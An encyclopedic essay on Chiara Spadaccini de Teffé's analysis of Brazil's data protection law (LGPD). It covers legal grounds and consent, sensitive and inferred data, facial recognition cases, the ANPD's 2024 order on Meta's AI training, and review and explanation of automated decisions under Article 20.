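# Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé on Brazil's data protection law, automated decisions and AI

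## Teffé's work and the legal grounds for using personal data

The Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, is Brazil's general data protection law. It sets the conditions under which companies, public bodies and individuals may use information about people. It applies to much of the artificial intelligence in Brazil, although it is not an AI law, because developers train AI systems on this information and firms use the systems to make decisions about people. Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé, a Brazilian scholar of civil and digital law, has written about the LGPD since its first years, mostly on the legal grounds for using data, on sensitive data, and on children.

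Teffé studied law at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, then took a master's degree (2016) and a doctorate (2022) in civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). The civil lawyer Gustavo Tepedino supervised the doctoral thesis, *Dados pessoais sensíveis* (2022), and Teffé published a book on the same subject that year. According to Teffé's *Currículo Lattes* (2023), the standard Brazilian academic CV, in June 2023 Teffé was teaching civil and digital law at IBMEC and coordinating research and publications for the postgraduate course in digital law that the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio) runs with UERJ. Most of Teffé's argument about the general rules of the LGPD is in two co-written articles, *Tratamento de dados pessoais na LGPD* (2020), with the data protection lawyer Mario Viola, and *O consentimento na circulação de dados pessoais* (2020),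 with Tepedino. The article with Viola reappeared as a chapter in Mendes, Doneda and colleagues' *Tratado de proteção de dados pessoais* (2023), a large multi-author treatise.

### What the law covers

The LGPD follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in defining personal data as any information related to an identified or identifiable natural person. Teffé and Viola defend the breadth of this definition by citing the 1983 census case, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that no data are insignificant under electronic processing, since a trivial item can gain new value. The term "processing" is equally broad and covers every operation from collection to deletion. A developer who copies web pages about people, stores them and trains a model on them is therefore processing personal data at each step.

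Article 4 exempts journalism, art, and individuals' private, non-economic uses of data from the law. Under certain conditions, it also exempts data from abroad that are not shared with Brazilian firms or bodies. Academic work is only partly exempt, because it still needs one of the law's grounds. Public security, defence and criminal investigation are also exempt, but Article 4 calls for a separate statute on them that must respect due process and the rights of the data subject, the person to whom the data relate. Anonymised data no longer count as personal data.

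Teffé and Viola describe the legal grounds as general formulas whose details the regulator (the ANPD), the legislature and the courts have to work out. The ANPD began as a National Authority. By 2026 it was a National Agency, with new powers to regulate, inspect and punish under a law of September 2025 and two decrees of May 2026.

Teffé works in the civil-constitutional tradition, whose scholars interpret private law (contracts, property, liability) through the values of the 1988 Constitution, above all human dignity. In their article, she and Tepedino distinguish economic interests from "existential" ones, which concern a person's identity and freedom. They place data protection in the second group because it protects personality rather than property, so it should prevail when it conflicts with an economic interest. Following the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, they add that nobody should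 use medical or genetic data for purely commercial ends. This method guides interpretation but does not decide cases alone, and in their article Teffé and Viola accept many ordinary commercial uses of data.

### Ten grounds and no ranking

Anyone who processes personal data within the law's scope needs at least one legal basis for doing so. Article 7 lists ten, and Article 11 has a separate, narrower list for sensitive data. Teffé and Viola discuss the ten bases in Article 7, giving examples and limits.

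| Ground in Article 7 | Examples and limits in Teffé and Viola |
| --- | --- |
| Consent | The data subject can withdraw it at any time |
| Legal or regulatory duty | Labour law, anti-corruption rules, record-keeping by internet providers |
| Public policies | Sanitation, aid to vulnerable people, school projects |
| Studies by research bodies | Public bodies or Brazilian non-profits only; anonymisation where possible |
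| Contract | A delivery address; a lender's checks before granting credit |
| Exercise of rights in legal proceedings | A party need not ask an opponent's consent to use evidence |
| Protection of life or physical safety | Phone location to find disaster victims; no use for general programmes |
| Protection of health | Health professionals, services and authorities only; the reach for health plans is unclear |
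| Legitimate interest | Fraud prevention, network security, personalised offers |
| Protection of credit | Credit scoring, which needs no consent but must come with clarifications on request |

Teffé and Viola read both lists as exhaustive, like the GDPR's, so a controller (the person or body that decides how and why to process data) cannot add new grounds. But some grounds are what Brazilian lawyers call *coringas* (wild cards), open-ended formulas with a degree of subjectivity. Legitimate interest is the obvious example. A use that fits no other ground will tend to be justified under one of these. Commercial AI developers quickly run out of other options. They cannot call themselves research bodies, since the LGPD reserves that term for public bodies and Brazilian non-profits. The contract ground is narrow too. Teffé and Viola follow the British regulator in holding that a shop may use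 a buyer's address to deliver the goods but cannot claim that profiling the buyer's tastes is necessary to the sale. In most cases that leaves consent or legitimate interest.

In both papers, Teffé holds that all the legal grounds in Article 7 are equal, even though consent is listed first. Where another ground plainly applies, Teffé and Viola think it safer for the controller to use that one, even if it could get consent. A person who consents can later withdraw it, whereas a party to a contract cannot stop the other side from keeping the data it needs to perform the contract.

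A narrower dispute concerns public bodies. Under Article 23, they must process data for a public purpose, in order to carry out their legal powers and duties. Laura Schertel Mendes and Danilo Doneda, two of the leading commentators on the law, argued in 2018 that this is an additional legal basis. Teffé and Viola disagree, arguing that an administration acts only as the law commands, so the grounds of legal duty and public policy already cover everything it does. In their view, Article 23 only adds conditions. A public body must publish what it does with data and on what authority, and must appoint a data protection officer. Their reading fits the law's closed list of legal bases better. In practice the two positions may differ little, because if every act of the administration counts as obedience to a legal duty, that ground becomes nearly as broad as the separate one Mendes and Doneda propose.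 The stricter reading constrains a ministry only if someone insists that it name the specific duty or policy it relies on.

### What counts as consent

The LGPD defines consent as a free, informed and unambiguous expression of agreement to processing for a determined purpose. Teffé's two articles explain each element of this definition in much the same words.

Consent is *free* if the person can refuse. According to both articles, the interpreter should consider the parties' bargaining power and the options the person really had. Consent is *informed* if the controller has explained, clearly and beforehand, the purpose, form and duration of the processing, who the controller is, with whom it shares the data, and what rights the person has. Misleading information makes the consent void. *Unambiguous* consent requires a positive act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Consent need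 not be in writing, but the controller bears the burden of proof, so Tepedino and Teffé recommend a double opt-in online, where the user fills in a form and then confirms through an emailed link. Consent must also be for a *determined purpose*, so blanket authorisations are void. The controller needs specific consent to pass the data to another controller.

Withdrawing consent must be free of charge and easy, and processing done before the withdrawal stays valid. But Teffé and both co-authors accept that someone who gives and withdraws consent abusively may owe compensation, under the old rule against contradicting one's own conduct.

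Teffé concludes from these elements that consent must be interpreted restrictively, which is the reading that matters most for AI. A controller may not extend consent to other means, a later moment or a different purpose, or, as the article with Tepedino adds, to other contexts or recipients. Someone who agreed in 2015 to let a photo service store pictures has not agreed to let it train an image model. This reading is in some tension with the LGPD, which requires the controller to inform the person before changing the purpose in a way that is incompatible with the original consent, and allows the person to then revoke consent. Taken literally, this rule lets the new use go ahead unless the person objects, while the restrictive reading implies that the person must opt in again. The restrictive reading is stronger in principle, since silence is not consent anywhere else in the law, but Teffé's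 articles report the notice rule without reconciling the two.

Consent presupposes a person who can choose, and Tepedino and Teffé take seriously the objection that many people can't. Large companies and states know far more than the ordinary citizen, and most consent is given through standard-form contracts that nobody can negotiate. They write that apparent agreement is in practice obedience to the will of the companies. They propose redesigning platforms and making consent granular, so that users can accept some uses of their data and refuse others. They borrow an example from a German handbook on the GDPR: a social network funded by behavioural advertising requires users to accept the advertising in order to join. Under granular consent, the network would have to offer a separate page where users choose which uses they allow and learn what follows from a refusal, and they would keep their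 access either way. Tepedino and Teffé also refuse to treat consent as a contract, because that would make personal data something users exchange for a service.

Separate choices answer the part of the objection that concerns bundling, where one click covers ten purposes. They do little for a user who faces forty switches and has no rival service to go to, and the statute gives that user only modest help. When a service depends on consent, the LGPD requires a prominent notice saying so, while the GDPR requires judges to examine closely whether the company demanded data it did not need. The other half of Teffé's answer does not rely on consent. Controllers must still meet their other duties when they have consent or when the law dispenses with it, and Tepedino and Teffé want groups as well as individuals to have legal means of control over data.

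### The legitimate interest test

Legitimate interest lets a controller process data without the data subject's consent, for its own lawful purposes or a third party's, unless the data subject's fundamental rights and freedoms prevail. It cannot be used for sensitive data. Teffé and Viola's rule of thumb is that the more invasive, unexpected or generic the processing is, the less likely legitimate interest is to justify it.

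The test comes from a 2014 opinion of the European data protection authorities, where it had four phases: the interest, its impact on the person, the balance between the two, and safeguards. Teffé and Viola adapt it to Article 10 of the LGPD, relying largely on the Brazilian scholar Bruno Bioni, and the steps change slightly.

1. *Purpose.* The controller needs a lawful interest, a clear benefit and a concrete situation. A vague commercial interest is not enough.
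2. *Necessity.* It may use only the data strictly necessary for that purpose, and should check whether another legal basis already covers the case.
3. *Balancing.* This is the main step. The new use must lie close to the one for which the controller collected the data, so that the person could expect it, and the controller must ask how it will affect people, above all whether it could expose them to discrimination.
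4. *Safeguards.* These include transparency, a way to opt out, and measures such as pseudonymisation that lower the risk.

They use a debt case from the British regulator to show that "expect" refers to what someone in a person's position should foresee, whatever that person would prefer. A customer stops paying and moves house without notice, and the finance company gives the customer's details to a collection agency. The customer would rather it didn't, but the legal ground still applies because anyone who owes money can reasonably foresee that the lender will try to collect it.

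Article 7 mentions the legitimate interests of third parties, but Article 10 mentions only those of the controller. Teffé and Viola leave this gap to scholars and the regulator, the ANPD. They also let controllers rely on legitimate interests to avoid bothering people with requests they would very likely accept. This is generous, since the controller has to guess what people would accept. The main check is an impact report, which Teffé and Viola recommend, where the controller documents the risks and the measures against them. They cite Marcel Leonardi's argument that the report must exist before the processing starts, because Article 10 lets the ANPD request it, which makes sense only if the controller has already written it.

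### Meta and the training of AI, 2024

The ANPD faced these questions when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could use "publicly available" information from its users to train generative AI. The consumer institute Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD and two other federal bodies that Meta had neither specified a purpose nor obtained consent. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the processing or face a fine of R$50,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The ANPD (2024) published the underlying vote by its director Miriam Wimmer the same day. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the regulator saw a risk of serious or irreparable damage, and the dispute concerned legitimate interest,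 the opt-out, transparency, sensitive data and children. Desinformante's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) considers the order legally well founded.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the regulator upheld the order but gave Meta more time to show compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*). On 30 August the ANPD approved a compliance plan and lifted the ban. Under the plan, Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users, make its privacy notice more precise and tell people of their right to object (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*). Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, by email and in the apps, and users could refuse to have their data used for training (Reuters, *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their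 personal data*, 2024).

Lifting the interim ban did not settle whether the training was lawful. In a technical note on who may take part in its inspections, the ANPD (2025) was still dealing with requests from Idec and Instituto Alana to join the Meta proceeding, and it does not seem to have issued a final decision since. It is taking up the general question separately, and another note by the ANPD (2025) compiles the answers to a public consultation on AI that covered legal bases and automated decisions.

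Teffé and Viola wrote four years before the case, so applying their tests to it is an inference and not their opinion. Consent is easy to assess because users who had accepted earlier terms had not agreed to this purpose, and their silence after a notice would not count as agreement.

It is harder to say whether Meta can rely on the posts being public. The LGPD waives consent for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. Teffé and Viola treat this as an authorisation in its own right, but only if it is unmistakable that the person intends and expects further processing. They also quote Bioni's example that a stranger may not harvest public social media profiles for marketing, because people opened those profiles in order to socialise. Meta, unlike a stranger, already has a relationship with its users, but a holiday picture posted in 2012 is hardly unmistakable evidence that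 the user expected it to be used for machine learning. Many posts also show or name other people who did not make that data public themselves.

Meta could pass the first step of the legitimate interest test if it stated a specific purpose, which Idec said was missing, because Teffé and Viola include improving products among their examples of legitimate interest. Necessity would depend on technical facts about how much data the model needs. Meta's case is weakest at the balancing step, since training a generative model is far from the use for which people posted. The compliance plan's notices and opt-out mainly fixed problems with the last step of the test. The notices can also change what people expect of posts they write afterwards, but not of posts already online. For those, the plan relies on users finding the objection form.

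Public posts contain a lot of information about people's religion, health and politics. This is sensitive data, and in any event legitimate interest is not a legal ground for processing it under Article 11.

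## Sensitive personal data, inference and facial recognition

The LGPD lists the kinds of data it treats as sensitive but doesn't explain why they are sensitive. Article 5, II covers data on racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, and membership of a trade union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation; data on health or sex life; and genetic or biometric data, when linked to a natural person. Teffé asks in her thesis what the category is for. The answer affects how far the protection should reach when a model can infer someone's religion from a location history, or an illness from a shopping basket.

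### Personality and non-discrimination

Teffé gives the category of sensitive data two foundations. The first is the free development of personality, which Article 1 names among the law's aims. People are entitled to choose how they live and to show that choice to others. Secrecy alone would not protect this, because people must also be able to express their faith and politics in public without suffering for it. The second foundation is non-discrimination. Teffé cites Rodotà's observation that lists of sensitive data look much like the lists of protected traits in anti-discrimination law.

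Article 6, IX bars processing for discriminatory purposes only when they are "unlawful or abusive", because some distinctions are legitimate. A church has to know who its members are, and an employer running a hiring programme for minorities has to know which applicants belong to a minority. Teffé therefore considers an outright ban on processing sensitive data unworkable and disproportionate.

Teffé describes direct discrimination as intentional and conscious, and indirect discrimination as conduct that looks neutral but harms a disadvantaged group, whether or not anyone meant it to. She holds that people and machines can both discriminate in either way. But intention is hard to apply as a test to machines. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from data in which men predominated and came to favour male applicants, which could happen without anyone intending it. Milena Oliva and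 Jeniffer Silva, whom Teffé quotes on this case, instead classify discrimination by the criterion used. It is direct if the decision rests on a forbidden trait such as colour or gender, and indirect if it rests on something apparently harmless, such as a home address. This definition suits algorithms better because an auditor can examine a model's inputs.

Taken literally, Article 6's ban on discriminatory "purposes" covers only deliberate discrimination. Teffé's broader reading depends on the constitutional principle of equality, which applies to unjust effects as well as motives.

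### When ordinary data become sensitive

The law lists sensitive data by subject, but harm usually comes from how someone uses the data. Teffé therefore proposes a "dynamic and contextual" reading of the list, with eight overlapping factors. These include the context and purpose of the processing, the interests of the controller and likely recipients, the other information available about the person, what technology can do now or may do later, and whether the result could stigmatise them.

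The hardest part of defining sensitive data is deciding how much the controller's purpose should count. Teffé would consider both what the controller intended and whether it was foreseeable that the processing would reveal sensitive information. If only intention counted, a company could escape the stricter rules by denying that it meant to draw sensitive conclusions. A careless company could also expose data from which others draw them. Intention still matters because a test based only on what a company can infer today would miss a case Teffé imagines, in which a company hoards behavioural data in the hope that some future technique will reveal people's health.

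Brazilian pharmacies, for example, offer discounts to customers who give their CPF, the national taxpayer number, and can record the medicines bought under each number. If a chain trains a model on years of receipts and finds that a certain mix of purchases usually precedes regular insulin purchases, it can label customers as probably diabetic before they buy any insulin. That label is health data, even though no doctor produced it. According to Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, whose work on inferences Teffé uses here, the receipts can also count as sensitive because they make the inference possible. If the chain only used them to restock its shelves, they would normally remain ordinary data.

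This reasoning has a basis in Article 11, § 1, which extends the stricter regime to any processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person, subject to specific legislation. Selling the diabetes label to an insurer would meet both conditions if the label is correct. Article 11 also forbids health plans from using health data to select risks.

However, the word "reveals" leaves unclear whether mistaken inferences are covered. If the customer was buying for a sick parent, the label is false and reveals nothing about the customer's health, but the premium may still go up. European commentators disagree about whether an inference has to be reliable before the strict rules apply. Teffé's premises suggest that the rules should cover mistaken inferences too, because a wrong guess can lead to the same discrimination as a correct one.

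Brazilian institutions have accepted that inferring sensitive information from ordinary data calls for stronger protection. In a 2021 guide on elections, which Teffé quotes, the ANPD applied the special regime for sensitive data to controllers who infer a person's religion, race or politics from a name, an address and a consumption profile. *Resenha à obra Dados pessoais sensíveis* (Faleiros Júnior, 2023), a review of the book that grew out of the thesis, links Teffé's argument to Enunciado 690, a statement that jurists adopted at a Federal Justice Council meeting in May 2022. The statement, which guides judges but does not bind them, extends the stronger protection to "sensitive processing" of personal data.

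Teffé concedes that it is now difficult to think of personal data that are not potentially sensitive. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude from the same problem that the distinction between ordinary and sensitive data is fundamentally flawed, at least as a way to control collection. Teffé keeps the distinction, drawing on Danilo Doneda's argument that sensitive data are more likely to be used to discriminate, even though other data can be used that way too. She also warns against stretching the category too far, because controllers would lose legal grounds they need and the label would lose its value.

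The warning is sensible, but it sets no limit on which data to protect. The two conditions in Article 11, § 1 are probably the best limit, since they depend on what a controller's processing reveals and whom it may harm. Considering future technology, as Teffé does, tends to extend protection beyond that limit, to data from which nobody can yet infer anything.

### Whether the list is closed

Teffé treats the list of sensitive data in Article 5, II of the LGPD as illustrative. She argues that data protection is a personality right, that Brazilian law does not limit such rights to a fixed list, and that the LGPD contains no statement that the list is exhaustive. She adds that a closed list would leave out needs that arise as society changes. Caitlin Mulholland and several other Brazilian scholars agree that the list is illustrative. Marcel Leonardi prefers a closed list because the restrictions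 on sensitive data are so heavy, and Teffé accepts that this would give controllers more certainty. Most commentators read the corresponding list in the GDPR as closed.

The dispute matters little for inferred data, since Article 11, § 1 can cover a postcode that reveals someone's race on either view. It matters more for data that expose people to discrimination without revealing anything on the list, most clearly data about criminal convictions and poverty. Teffé would extend the stricter protection to both in some contexts. Misuse of a criminal record can stop a former prisoner from starting a new life, and Brazil's 2011 law on credit records already classes social origin as sensitive.

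On the text alone, Leonardi has the better argument. Article 5's definition of sensitive data contains no "such as" to suggest that the list is open. Teffé cites Article 11, § 1 as a sign of openness, but that paragraph refers to processing that reveals sensitive data, so it seems to assume that the category is already defined. The purpose of the category, however, favours Teffé. A court that treated the list as closed could still apply Article 6's general ban on discriminatory processing to some of these cases, but the controller would then avoid the stricter grounds in Article 11 and could still rely on legitimate interest.

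### Highly sensitive data

Teffé suggests a further class of "highly sensitive" data, because some sensitive data are more dangerous than others. Whether data belong in this class depends on their type, what they disclose and whom they concern.

The first group consists of certain health, genetic and biometric data. Disclosing that someone has broken a leg rarely does much harm, but disclosing HIV status, mental illness or some genetic traits can lead to a person losing a job. In a 2021 case that Teffé cites, a city's website had let anyone with a patient's CPF and date of birth open his medical record, which showed that he had HIV. The São Paulo appeal court increased his damages for the humiliation he suffered at work.

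The second group is certain sensitive data about people whom Brazilian lawyers call hypervulnerable. Teffé focuses on children and adolescents, older people, and people with disabilities, and gives a child's biometric data as an example. She does not want the label to reduce anyone's legal capacity, and she takes seriously the criticism that the law should not presume decline from age alone.

Teffé proposes this as an interpretation of existing law, based on the Constitution and the statutes that protect these groups. She offers it for discussion and does not fix a closed list. It creates no new legal grounds for processing, but in practice controllers would need stronger technical and legal safeguards. The ANPD's 2022 rules for small organisations partly follow the same logic. They treat processing that uses sensitive data, or any data about children, adolescents or older people, as high-risk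 only if it also meets a general criterion, such as being large-scale.

Teffé does favour new, more specific Brazilian legislation on genetic data. She points to a 2008 US statute that bars genetic discrimination in employment and health insurance.

In the 2022 book, Teffé replaced "highly sensitive" in the section's title with a reference to hypervulnerable people and high-risk contexts. The new title fits the contextual method better, since the old one suggests a fixed class of data. Faleiros Júnior agrees that the law, properly interpreted, supports extra protection for these groups.

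### The grounds in Article 11

Under Article 11, a controller can process sensitive data only with specific consent or, where the processing is indispensable, on one of seven other grounds. Six are close to grounds in Article 7: legal duty, public policy, research, the exercise of rights, protection of life and protection of health. Article 11 has no separate contract ground, but its version of the exercise of rights includes rights under a contract. The seventh ground, which has no counterpart in Article 7, covers preventing fraud and protecting the data subject's security when identifying and authenticating registrations in electronic systems.

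The legal bases for processing sensitive data do not include credit protection or legitimate interest. Teffé adds that when an operation mixes sensitive and ordinary data, the stricter regime should prevail. A company therefore cannot justify a mixed training set by pointing out that most of the data is ordinary.

Consent under Article 11 must be "specific and highlighted, for specific purposes". Teffé and Tepedino recommend granular choices for consent in general, and Teffé reads "specific" as demanding them more strongly here than for ordinary data. "Highlighted" means that the request stands out in the document. Bruno Bioni thinks "express", the GDPR's word, would have been clearer, but expects much the same result in practice. Some scholars infer that consent takes priority over the other grounds because Article 11 lists it in a separate item. Mulholland and Faleiros Júnior disagree.

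Even if a request for consent is highlighted, consent is invalid when people cannot refuse. Teffé borrows the British regulator's example of a gym that lets members in only by facial recognition. The members' consent is invalid because they cannot enter without the scan. If the gym also accepts a card or a code, members who choose the face scan can consent validly. Workers are in a weaker position than gym members. Teffé cites a press report that Amazon's delivery drivers in the United States had to sign a biometric consent form in 2021 or lose their jobs. She concludes that employers should avoid relying on consent, especially for sensitive data.

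The fraud ground is the obvious one for a bank that asks for a selfie when a customer opens an account. Its wording is narrow, and it does not apply where the data subject's fundamental rights prevail. Comparing a customer's face with the one on file fits the wording. A shop that scans everyone at the door to find known thieves has a much weaker case, because the shoppers are not registering for anything and the shop is protecting itself. The shop cannot rely on legitimate interest either.

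A company that wants to train a commercial model on faces or medical records has few options under the LGPD. It does not qualify as a research body. The health ground may cover a diagnostic tool while a clinic is using it, but building a product from old patient files is harder to describe as a health procedure. Article 11 also has no equivalent of the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public, so finding the data online does not solve the problem. The company will usually need consent from each person, or data anonymised thoroughly enough that the LGPD no longer applies.

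These limits also make it harder to test models for bias. To find out whether a credit model treats Black applicants worse, a developer generally has to know or estimate who is Black, and estimating it is a sensitive inference. Article 11 has no legal ground specifically for such tests. Teffé wants developers to build non-discrimination into AI systems from the design stage, but a strict application of Article 11 hinders one of the most direct ways to check for discrimination.

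### Facial recognition

Teffé reports the British regulator's view that a photograph becomes biometric data only when software applies technical processing to the face, usually by turning it into a digital template for matching. Under the GDPR, biometric data fall into the special categories only when the controller processes them to identify someone uniquely. The LGPD has no such condition. An image can also be sensitive if the controller uses it to infer race, health or religion.

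The missing condition matters for systems that analyse faces for purposes other than identifying people. Emotion recognition software finds a face, measures the position of features such as the eyebrows, and assigns the expression to a category such as joy or anger. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, announced platform doors that showed advertisements and filmed passengers' reactions. The system estimated each viewer's gender, age group and emotion to help the company sell advertising more effectively.

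Idec and other organisations sued for at least R$100 million. In May 2021 a first-instance court held that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' rights over their image, the special protection of sensitive data, and consumer law. It awarded R$100,000 in collective damages and prohibited the company from capturing images, sounds or other personal data through the doors without passengers' prior consent.

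Teffé, who had published a chapter on facial recognition with Elora Fernandes in 2020, agrees with the court's analysis but doubts that consent could make the system lawful. Many passengers have no alternative to the metro, so they cannot freely refuse. She also finds the system's purpose hardly legitimate because it is purely commercial and serves no significant public interest, which is a stronger objection than the court's. Relying on consent also poses a practical problem, because a camera pointed at a platform will film people who refused along with those who agreed.

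Companies can pressure people in less obvious ways. In June 2021 Idec sent a formal notice to the owner of the Droga Raia pharmacies after customers reported having to register a fingerprint to get discounts. Customers lost little by refusing, but the fingerprint would have joined a purchase history that might already reveal illnesses. A leak of biometric data is also harder to repair, because people can't replace a fingerprint as they can a password. Teffé therefore wants controllers to consider less invasive methods first, and to use encryption, impact assessments and technical audits if they do collect biometric data.

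These safeguards largely do not apply to policing. Article 4 exempts data processing for public security, so police who scan the same metro platform for suspects do not need a ground in Article 11. ViaQuatro could not have used this exemption for its advertising. Even for security work, Article 4 allows private companies to process such data only in procedures under the authority of a public body.

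Government databases make the boundary harder to maintain. The LGPD applies when an agency records a person's face to issue an identity document, but the exemption covers a later police search of the same database for a suspect. A 2017 law created a national civil identification system that uses the electoral courts' biometric records, and a 2019 law authorised a national bank of fingerprints and other biometric data at the Ministry of Justice. A 2018 health ministry order links birth declarations to biometric records of the baby and mother. Teffé warns that collecting biometrics from birth would let the state and companies track people throughout their lives.

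## Automated decisions under Article 20: review, explanation and transparency

A lender can have a valid legal ground for all the data it holds about an applicant and still refuse the loan because its model is faulty. Article 20 of the LGPD addresses this problem by letting people request a review of automated decisions about them and information about how those decisions were made.

Teffé has written less about Article 20 than about consent or sensitive data. In 2020 she and Medon published *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias*, an article on companies that delegate decisions to AI. They warn that automated decisions can violate fundamental rights, and to prevent this they want transparency, some means of control, participation by the person affected, and correction of the input data.

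### What the article covers

The opening paragraph of Article 20 gives data subjects the right to request review of decisions made "solely" through automated processing that affect their interests. It expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Under § 1, the controller must provide, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If the controller withholds that information because of secrecy, § 2 allows the ANPD to audit the processing for discrimination.

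The word "solely" raises the question of whether Article 20 covers a decision that an employee approves without reviewing it. When the ANPD consulted the public on AI, participants broadly agreed that human involvement must be significant for a decision to fall outside the article. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 20 by adding a token human approval.

They disagreed about intermediate decisions, such as a score that one firm calculates and another uses. Some thought that an output used in a wider assessment is not a decision. Others wanted Article 20 to cover any step that influences the result. The EU's Court of Justice took the second approach in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling does not bind Brazilian courts, but its reasoning suits Article 20 too. Without it, the agency could deny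 having refused anyone, while the lender could claim not to know how the score was calculated.

Some participants also wanted to limit review to high-risk decisions and exclude profiling for targeted advertising. The wording of Article 20 goes against both proposals, since it refers only to "interests" and explicitly mentions consumer profiles. Their better argument is that choosing which advertisement to show is not always a "decision". Some said the same of generative AI, because a language model only predicts the next words. That may be true when a chatbot writes a poem, but an employer that uses the same model to rank CVs and reject the bottom half is making decisions with it.

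### The European comparison

Teffé and Medon compare Article 20 with recital 71 of the GDPR, a non-binding part of the preamble that explains the regulation's rule on automated decisions in Article 22.

| | LGPD, Article 20 | GDPR, Article 22 and related provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Controllers may automate decisions; people can request review afterwards | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent |
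| Decisions covered | Those that affect the person's interests | Those with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Human involvement | Not mentioned | A right to human intervention under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Information | Criteria and procedures, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved; recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision |
| Trade secrets | A limit in the article itself | A limit in recital 63 |
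| Regulator | A specific power to audit for discrimination when a controller invokes secrecy | General supervisory powers |

The Brazilian article therefore covers more decisions but gives people weaker rights over each one. Under Recital 71, controllers should also use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. Teffé and Medon note that, under the recital, such decisions should not concern children, a safeguard Brazilian law lacks.

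### How the law lost human review

The LGPD originally gave people a right to review "by a natural person". In December 2018 the government deleted those words through Provisional Measure 869, an executive act that has immediate force but lapses unless Congress converts it into law. Congress then restored human review in a more flexible form, under ANPD rules that would take into account the size of the organisation and the volume of its processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that provision when signing Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019, and the veto stood.

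Teffé and Medon discuss the veto in a footnote that mostly quotes an article by De Luca. According to De Luca, Brasscom, an association of technology companies, suggested the veto, arguing that compulsory human review would harm start-ups and the adoption of AI. De Luca replied that it makes no sense to leave the review of an automated decision to another algorithm. Danilo Doneda, however, saw a weakness in the vetoed paragraph, which he thought left room to argue that people would have no right to human review until the ANPD issued its rules.

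These criticisms are De Luca's and Doneda's. Teffé and Medon themselves say only that the new law "seems" to have removed human review, and that people debate whether such review should be compulsory. Teffé and Viola mention the same debate in a footnote. Teffé and her coauthors take no side in either article, and the thesis's discussion of profiling and privacy by design does not settle the question.

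The case against compulsory human review is mainly historical. The law once required a natural person to carry out the review, but there was open political dispute over the requirement and a veto removed it. On this argument, restoring the requirement through interpretation would undo the veto. Participants in the ANPD's consultation added that human review is expensive and that reviewers have their own biases, including a tendency to trust the machine.

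Defenders of human intervention can answer that the veto did not change the word "review". They can argue that reviewing a decision means examining it again, which running the same model on the same data does not do. They can also cite the law's principles of transparency and non-discrimination. These arguments support a narrower duty to offer a review that can correct a wrong decision, which for some errors requires a person, but the legislative history is too clear for them to justify a human reviewer in every case.

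Teffé and Medon come closest to supporting human control when they discuss liability. They argue that managers may be liable if they follow an AI system's recommendation uncritically or supply it with bad data. Managers may also be liable for ignoring the system, for example if the company had resolved that the system must approve all business partners. Teffé and Medon ask whether a manager may delegate a decision entirely to a machine, but give no general answer. The threat of liability gives companies a reason to keep a competent person involved, but it does not entitle a rejected applicant to speak to that person.

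### Is there a right to an explanation?

In one article, Teffé and Viola state that Article 20 establishes a right to explanation, although the words they cite in support are about review, and they put § 1 in a footnote. In another, Teffé and Medon more cautiously attribute this view to some legal scholars ("part of the doctrine"), who find the right in Article 20 "to some extent" and derive it from the principle of transparency.

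Other writers are more definite. Sardinha (2022), in *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas*, holds that the LGPD expressly provides for both review and explanation. Silva and Cruz find review in the opening paragraph of Article 20 and explanation in § 1.

The textual objection is that the law does not use the word "explanation". "Criteria and procedures" could mean just a general description of how the system works. A lender could then give every applicant the same list of factors, without telling those it rejects why it refused their loan.

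But § 1 refers to the criteria used for "the automated decision", in the singular, requires the information to be adequate, and comes directly after the right to review. A general list of criteria rarely tells people what to ask a reviewer to check, so the better reading is that they are entitled to the main reasons for their own result, though not necessarily to the mathematics. Participants in the ANPD's consultation agreed that explanations should mainly let people question the decision, and that people need to understand its normative logic more than its technical logic.

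The same participants disagreed about what counts as a trade secret. Some included the whole method of processing. That goes too far, because if the criteria were always secret, § 1 would leave the controller with nothing to disclose. The text fits better with a reading in which the controller should disclose the factors that counted in the decision but may keep the code or exact formula secret.

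### A refused loan

Suppose Ana applies online for a loan of R$10,000. The lender's model uses her payment history, income, postcode and type of phone to give her a score of 540. The minimum is 600, so the system rejects her application within seconds, and no employee sees it.

Ana can ask for a review of the refusal and for the criteria and procedures behind it. Other provisions of the LGPD let her see her data and have errors corrected. Brazil's 2011 law on credit records had already given consumers similar rights to know the main elements of a risk analysis and to request review of a fully automated decision.

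A useful answer would name the two factors that lowered her score the most, an unpaid debt from March and her postcode, and the source of the debt record. The lender could withhold its code and the exact weight of each factor. It could probably also withhold the minimum score, since applicants could use that to manipulate their scores.

If the debt belongs to another woman with the same name, the lender can correct the record and run the model again. Ana then scores 610 and gets the loan without needing a human reviewer.

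An automated review would not help if the real problem were Ana's postcode. Suppose most people in her neighbourhood are poor and Black, and the model has learned to give lower scores to everyone who lives there. The model will return 540 however many times the lender runs it. The veto matters most in cases like this, because only someone with the authority to override the score, or to stop the model from using postcodes, can change the result.

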